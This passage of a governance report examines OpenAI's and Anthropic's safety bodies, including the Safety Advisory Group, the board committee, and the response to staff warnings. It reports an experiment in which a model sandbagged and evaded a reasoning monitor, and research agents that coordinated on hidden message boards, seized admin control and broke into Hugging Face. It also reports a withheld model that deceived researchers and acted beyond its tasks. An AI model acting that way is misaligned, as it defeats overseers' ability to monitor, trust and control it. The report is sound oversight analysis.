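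The group can request deeper tests and seek independent opinions, which gives it better access to evidence than a committee that sees only a launch team's file. Outside testers also examined Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent.

A harder problem is that Astra can hide what it can do. In one experiment in the system card, OpenAI told the model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate failures, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. This casts little doubt on the Critical finding in cybersecurity,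 since a model can't earn a high score by holding back. It casts more doubt on the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because those rest partly on low scores.

Under OpenAI's rules, the group can advise and ask for more evidence, but it can't delay or stop a release. The joint board with Microsoft had more formal power, if former staff are right that releases needed its approval. The group's threshold findings carry more weight than its recommendations because once it finds that a model is Critical, the framework's published requirements apply. A chief executive who ignored them would be breaking the company's own rules as well as rejecting advice.

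The framework does not require the chief executive to explain an override. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and to publish its own reasons for major releases. It could keep both promises without revealing that the chief executive and the group disagreed. By contrast, an EPA administrator who rejects the clean air committee's advice must publicly explain the difference.

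The framework gives the group no staff of its own, so it relies on the people who run the tests. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team therefore matters. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The two accounts could describe the same reorganization, since a team can keep its name after other teams take over much of its work.

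The change would not have violated the framework either way. The 2023 version made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations and synthesizing the reports, but the 2025 version does not assign this work to a named team. If separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks, the Safety Advisory Group's members may have to combine the findings themselves, on top of their other work.

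OpenAI publishes a great deal about Astra's tests and safeguards but almost nothing about the Safety Advisory Group's deliberations. Its framework doesn't list the group's members or require OpenAI to publish the group's recommendations. However, OpenAI has already promised a summary of each recommendation to any employee who asks. If it published that summary with the system card, with the sensitive parts removed, outsiders could see whether the group and the chief executive agreed.

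## The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release that the chief executive wants to make. The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory panel that included Altman. By the end of October 2025, it belonged to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the company had promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep its powers.

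### How Altman left the committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, and disclosed in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led the committee. Its other members were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

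That membership met Guston's requirement that people from both sides take part. But six of the nine founding members were Altman or people who worked for him, and much of their job was to judge his decisions.

After the committee's 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman left, and the announcement listed no employees as members. Fortune (2024) noted that the committee also gained the authority to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

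When the committee became independent, it lost its employee members, who knew the models best. Of the four remaining members, only Kolter was an AI researcher by profession. OpenAI arranged for company leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and for the members to receive regular technical reports and meet safety and security staff. The committee's early work included reviewing the evaluations of o1, a model OpenAI released that month.

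The announcement gave the power to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board", which left open whether the committee's four members could hold up a release that the other directors wanted. OpenAI (2025) was clearer in a document for the Paris AI summit that February, where it wrote that the committee itself has this authority.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the plan proceed on conditions after reviewing it for a year.

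Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 concessions. In September 2026 it published its view of how well OpenAI was keeping them. Seven of the concessions directly concern the committee.

| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's assessment |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Potentially noncompliant |
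| The committee belongs to the nonprofit, oversees safety and security, and has a contractual right to approve company actions | Presumed compliant |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Presumed compliant |
| The committee may require safeguards, up to halting a release | Compliant |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources at no cost | Potentially noncompliant |
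| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined |
| The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | To be determined |

The first commitment is the most unusual. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to weigh a safety or security problem against the revenue they would lose by fixing it. The "potentially noncompliant" rating is based on the company's security incidents of the past year. Those incidents are weak evidence of what the directors considered, since a board that considers only safety can still make mistakes.

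The rule excludes profit as a reason for a decision, but even if every director follows it, it does not settle how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that a quick release serves that mission because people would get a useful product sooner, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

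The other limit is that someone must decide which matters count as "safety and security". A launch date is usually a commercial decision, but it becomes a safety matter if someone doubts the test results. Drawing the line between the two is a case of boundary work. If executives classify a question as commercial, the directors may consider financial interests in deciding it, and the committee may never hear of it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security".

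Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). But they also made those powers somewhat harder to withdraw. OpenAI had created them by its own decision and, before October 2025, could presumably have withdrawn them the same way. Now it would have to break commitments to two state law enforcement officials. The agreements still give the committee less protection than a statute, which the clean air committee has.

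### Kolter's testimony

In the same interview, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter answered six months later in *Musk v. Altman*, when OpenAI called him as a witness on May 12, 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, reported his statement that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the court transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back.

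Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that any safety board at OpenAI has slowed a release. He was not a neutral witness, since OpenAI called him partly to answer the charge that it puts profit before safety. He testified that this had not been his experience, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But he was under oath, and the committee's records could contradict him if he were wrong.

His testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. A request for one more week to finish a test is very different from a request to rebuild a model's safeguards. The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The committee can halt a release, so it is a little odd that it describes itself as requesting a delay, though that may just be how directors talk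 to a company they expect to cooperate.

The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. Committee members usually cannot run a test themselves, but they can notice that one is missing and decline to finish their review until they see the results. The clean air committee used its closure letters in much the same way. A request for data is also easy to make, because the committee does not have to accuse anyone of planning an unsafe launch.

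### Three decisions in September 2026

OpenAI made three major decisions about its most capable models in September 2026. The public record does not show what part the committee played in any of them.

The first was the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders should have briefed the committee on it, and they very likely did, since it was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety overview for the launch does not mention the committee. The members may have approved the release, asked for more data beforehand or attached conditions.

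The second was the pause in training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1. It is unclear whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards, and whether it could have ordered it. OpenAI describes the power to delay as applying to releases, and a model in training is not a release. The contractual right covers company "actions relating to safety and security", which might include a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

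The third decision came during the pause. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Staff had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

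CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI described holding back the model as its own choice. That leaves unclear who within the company made the decision. If the committee blocked the release, it used its strongest power. If Altman withdrew the model on the advisory group's recommendation, the company's internal process can stop a launch without the directors. Research leaders may also have given up on the model before either body reviewed it.

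Even in that last case, the committee could have had some influence, because executives who expect hard questions about a deceptive model have a reason to drop it before anyone asks. But the withdrawal is better evidence about OpenAI than about its committee, since outsiders can't distinguish this influence from the executives' own good judgment.

### Part-time directors without known staff

Not For Private Gain's main practical complaint is that the committee lacks the people to do its job. All its members are part-time directors. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on its charitable grants and general operations. The group found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the nonprofit oversee the company.

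In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, one of the report's signatories and general counsel of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it was "actually able to hire staff". Calvin is not a neutral critic, because OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home while preparing its defence against Musk, but his complaint in September followed from the condition he had stated ten months earlier.

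When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the nonprofit's leaders have lost sight of their duty to oversee. That inference is a bit harsh, since the question was about research and the group accepts that the nonprofit is not designed to do any. But an overseer that does no research still needs someone who can check the research, like the auditors on the Health Effects Institute's staff.

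Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and the company has promised the committee regular contact with its safety teams. A small independent office would struggle to match their knowledge of the models. But these employees work for the executives whose launches the committee reviews, so they may have an incentive to understate risks.

The group also objects to how closely the Foundation's board and the company's board overlap. When the group wrote, all ten Foundation directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It identified commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten. D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the committee, and his tie is through Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each run a company that buys OpenAI's products.

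The mission-only rule partly answers this objection. If directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions on the company's board too, sitting on both boards should create no conflict over safety. In practice, people find it hard to set aside a conflict even when a charter requires it. The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's success, since the money it can give away depends on its stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion.

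OpenAI has also kept some documents private, including the contract that gives the committee its approval right, the board resolution that defines its authority, and the agreement under which the company provides the nonprofit with staff and resources. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee's rights will survive that sale. Outsiders cannot check whether they would without seeing the contract.

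OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the required annual report. It had not published one by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain completed its review, but it had not clearly missed a deadline, because the restructuring's first anniversary fell in late October. The group asked OpenAI to explain in the first report when the committee had exercised its powers, what resources the committee had, and how it learned of security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

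### Paul Christiano's appointment

One of the gaps narrowed within days, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on model evaluations at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

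He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment, more than a month before the deadline, appears to make him the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The Foundation linked the appointment to the commitments made to the attorneys general, but did not present it as a reply to Not For Private Gain.

Christiano explained his reasons in a September 9 post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He stressed that these figures were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

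He argues that AI may soon do AI research without human help, and that each improvement would produce more and better AI researchers. He thinks this loop could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Faster progress would make that problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it.

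Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

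The committee currently does badly by that standard. Kolter refused in 2025 to discuss its decisions, which was understandable, since executives might be less frank if their discussions became public. But outsiders can't verify behaviour they never hear about, and they learned of the two formal delays only because Musk sued.

The Foundation's announcement ends with a note that Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his title at the government center, so the recusal almost certainly applies to his work there and not to the committee, which deals with the same matters. The government would then lose his help with evaluating models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

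His arrival gives the committee a second AI researcher who can recognize a weak evaluation, but it does not give the committee staff. The pause followed a specific incident, and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra came after the model failed specific tests, so he should not be credited with either just because both came within three weeks of his post.

### Compared with the advisory group

The six questions bring out how differently OpenAI has designed its two safety boards.

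| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's board |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Company evaluators, with outside opinions on request | Company leaders and safety staff |
| What can it do by rule? | Recommend and ask for more tests | Require safeguards, delay or stop a release |
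| Must anyone explain an override? | No | No known duty to explain publicly |
| Does it have its own staff? | None under the framework | None known |
| What is public? | Its role, but not its members or advice | Its members, its main powers and a little testimony |

Altman can reject the advisory group's recommendation without breaking OpenAI's rules, but if he released a model that the committee had halted, the company would be breaking its commitments to California and Delaware. He sits on the nonprofit's board, so he has some say, along with the other directors, in who joins the committee.

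This makes the committee the closest thing OpenAI has to a body with a second principal. Its members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the attorneys general can ask whether the company has kept its word. The weakness is in the link between the committee and the advisory group, which sees the test results first. The chief executive decides how to respond to those results before or while the directors learn of them. As of early September 2026, the Preparedness Framework did not mention that the committee could require safeguards or stop a release, because OpenAI had last updated it six months before the restructuring. An evaluator who consulted the framework about a disputed launch would not have learned of these powers.

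Being bypassed is therefore a greater danger to the committee than being overridden. The committee cannot halt a trial that nobody tells it about, which was the joint board's problem in India. Kolter has the right to observe the company's board meetings, which helps him follow matters that are raised there. He needs executives or staff to tell him about earlier decisions, such as which tests to run or whether to keep training a model after a security failure.

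The attorneys general can check some of this themselves. OpenAI's leaders must meet their offices regularly, and a clause entitles the attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Those experts could compare the evaluators' original results with what the committee received. Nothing about the meetings is public, so it is not known whether either office has asked for such a comparison.

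## How staff warnings travel to OpenAI's safety bodies

The Safety and Security Committee can act only on what reaches it, and two episodes in 2026 show how a warning can fail to reach it. In the summer, OpenAI staff noticed odd behaviour by the company's AI agents weeks before some of those agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. The three then warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

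### What staff noticed from May to July

OpenAI was training new research models and testing how well they could hack. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with software tools. OpenAI meant many of them to work alone and without internet access. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never planned to release. Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

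| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation whose agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation "was not required". |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline the same day. |
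| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not notice. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | Another security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. Staff begin to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later. |
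| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own incident to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that eight days later its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders therefore treated the July outage as a security problem. Their teams closed the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one by July 8.

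It is less clear who had the authority to stop the tests. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else could have decided differently, and OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart on July 7. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so this was probably not clear to everyone in June.

### Why the warnings stopped

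The June 27 decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. A hacking evaluation is supposed to produce alarming activity, so a security alert during one may mean only that the test is working. An on-call engineer who halted an expensive run at every alert would soon have to justify the interruptions. The agents were also only looking for answers to their test questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

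The responders' findings did not clearly belong to any one team. A security engineer would see a software flaw and fix it, while an alignment researcher, whose job is to keep models acting as their developers intend, might have worried more that agents were cooperating in ways nobody had authorized. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several kinds of specialist. Classifying an event is boundary work too, because the label determines who hears about it next.

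A chain of sensible judgments can still lose most of the important warnings. Suppose a warning must pass through four people to reach the committee, and each passes on 70 percent of the important ones. Only about 24 percent would arrive (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Adding a second route with the same losses would raise the figure to about 42 percent, provided the people on it judged independently. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding a separate route can help more than asking one person to be more careful. Removing the layers would not work, because four or five directors cannot read every alert.

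OpenAI's automated monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating or sabotage, could have helped, but nobody had switched it on for these evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was less forgiving, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

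In the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company improved some of its monitoring using lessons from the incident. The post is also franker than the technical report published the same day. OpenAI writes in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post it writes that they "should have".

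### When leadership and the committee heard

OpenAI writes that its teams reported regularly to executives after working out the scope of the incident, around July 20. By July 24, the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", a spokesperson said, according to Fortune (2026).

Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that preceded the attack. OpenAI's technical report introduces the committee and the Safety Advisory Group at the end, as bodies that reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The prototype was never going on sale, so no release review would have brought it to either body.

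The outside review of the incident did not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine how the agents had behaved. They published 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. That period suits a study of the agents because it covers most of the attack, but it leaves out the May sighting, the June 27 advice and the discussions that led to the restart, which OpenAI is reviewing itself.

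### The three dismissals

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If the findings are accurate, OpenAI had a serious reason to act. Safety researchers see unreleased models and unfixed security flaws, and the company cannot give them that access unless it trusts them to follow its rules on sharing what they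 learn. A good record on safety would not excuse an employee who ignored those rules.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote the week after they lost their jobs. Some of the letter responds to rumours rather than to anything OpenAI had announced.

Korbak wrote that he had tried to follow the existing policies on outside contacts, which the company was still working out during an unprecedented investigation. According to the Associated Press, he said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He wrote that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents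 before sharing them.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which the executive had given her for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They added that nobody had asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

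Both sides could be mostly right. OpenAI may have found conduct that broke a written policy, while the researchers followed practices that their managers had accepted for months. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policies, the investigation's findings and the messages.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, concluded more broadly that the dismissals expose the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, and a disputed personnel case is not enough to support his conclusion. But whoever is right, remaining employees who cannot tell which rule their colleagues broke will probably avoid doing anything similar. An evaluator who might once have asked a friend at METR whether a half-formed worry sounded serious might now drop it.

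### What the letter asked for

Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote to all three because, in their words, "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The letter does not explain who sits on the Mission Advisory Council or how its job differs from the other two bodies'. The requests were the same for each of them:

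1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place independent safety assessors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to limit their access or to end its work with METR.
2. It should not make its models harder to monitor for as long as it relies on reading their reasoning to keep them safe.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organizations. The three also asked it to share the letter widely among employees.

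Not all of the addressees could do much about this. The Safety Advisory Group answers to the chief executive, and although the committee is more independent, management normally handles dismissals. The two sides disagree about whether these dismissals were also a safety matter. OpenAI maintains that they had nothing to do with safety, in which case the committee has little reason to look into them. But if they discourage people from reporting dangers, they affect the evidence the committee uses for all its decisions. The committee could take up the third request without deciding who was right, since clearer rules would help staff in either case.

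### Internal reports and a petition

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets anyone at the company report a suspected violation of the framework through its Raising Concerns Policy. Such a policy works best when someone has broken a rule, but the team that saw the message board in late May was dealing with a machine's strange behavior and had no misconduct to report.

OpenAI has since created a route better suited to such sightings. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. OpenAI released it with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it or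 stop using it.

Staff have also bypassed their managers as a group. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularized Wang's use of the word "pacing" for slowing AI development to match progress on safety. By August the company's leaders were using the word too. When OpenAI explained its training pause that month, Pachocki said it was important to build tools for coordinating "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". The staff may have persuaded their leaders, or they may have already agreed and adopted a term they liked.

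A petition with nearly 400 signatures is hard for a middle manager to filter out or a chief executive to ignore. But a petition can convey only a simple message that many people already agree with, so it would have been no use to an engineer who had found one odd log file in May.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside expert could also bring warnings to the committee, but only with access to the right evidence. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, one day before the alert that on-call staff judged not serious enough to stop the run. OpenAI had let METR use the model remotely, which would not have revealed messages that agents left on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the evaluation before METR could publish it.

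OpenAI then began to give outside evaluators more access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test that found new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that would send people to work inside the company.

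| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

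Outside evaluators work with OpenAI on different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, records of past training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

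If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The directors on the committee will therefore see evidence without OpenAI's executives first selecting or summarizing it, although OpenAI still decides what Transluce can see.

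The public will learn less than the committee. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of these, a research prototype. If Transluce found something similar in another prototype, it could tell the committee but not the public.

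Critics focused on the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

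Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the company had chosen credible partners but had not kept Altman's September promise, and that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. His overall judgment seems fair, since OpenAI has granted much more than METR had in June, when OpenAI staff could veto the whole publication, but still much less than a new employee gets in the first week.

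### The case for confidentiality

Some of the limits have good reasons. Describing an unrepaired security flaw in a report would help attackers, so OpenAI privately told the maker of the compromised software about its weakness in July. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI also has trade secrets to protect from competitors, and its staff may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to quote them.

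Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable argument for this rule, too, because employees can be wrong or, like Sutskever in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, know a story only secondhand. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

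These arguments are about what the public should see, and they do not justify keeping the same information from the Safety and Security Committee, whose members already have a duty of oversight and can keep a secret. An employee who is not on Apollo's approved list can still approach its team, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Someone who had seen the message board in May and worried that managers were not taking it seriously might not want to talk on those terms. OpenAI could let the assessors tell the committee about such approaches first, which would keep them confidential without making the employee go through management.

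## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's chief executive may reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer together approve the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the training and release plans that depend on them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic, has the right to elect most of the directors who supervise them both.

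The officer's powers come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

### From risk report to decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report goes through four steps.

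1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticize the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
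4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the trust.

Directors and trustees therefore usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The exception concerns "marginal risk", the argument that Claude adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risks. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Requiring outside consent here is sensible because executives are most likely to use the argument under competitive pressure. But someone has to judge whether it played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgment calls about its own meaning to the officer.

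The officer's other jobs include proposing changes to the policy, checking major contracts against it, making sure that safety work has enough resources and receiving reports of violations. When OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed, OpenAI's framework named nobody to settle the question. Anthropic's policy assigns such questions to the officer, though the officer works for the company.

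Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If only its staff use a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Employees may therefore be using such a model before outsiders hear of it, but Anthropic must revisit the decision to let them use it in its next Risk Report.

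At least 200 employees receive the full report. The public version is the same document with passages removed, and Anthropic must disclose each removal. This is weaker than the IPCC's split between a technical report and its summary, because the public never sees the complete text. But those employees, and any outside reviewers who receive a fuller version, can tell whether the cuts are misleading.

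### What Anthropic stopped promising

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

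Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

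Before the rewrite, the officer and the chief executive mainly had to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required protections were in place. They must now also explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. The new rule describes the choice more honestly, but it also makes it much harder to call a decision to proceed a violation.

The trust gained some powers in the same period. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has had to get its approval for the choice of outside reviewers and brief it regularly.

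### How the trust chooses directors

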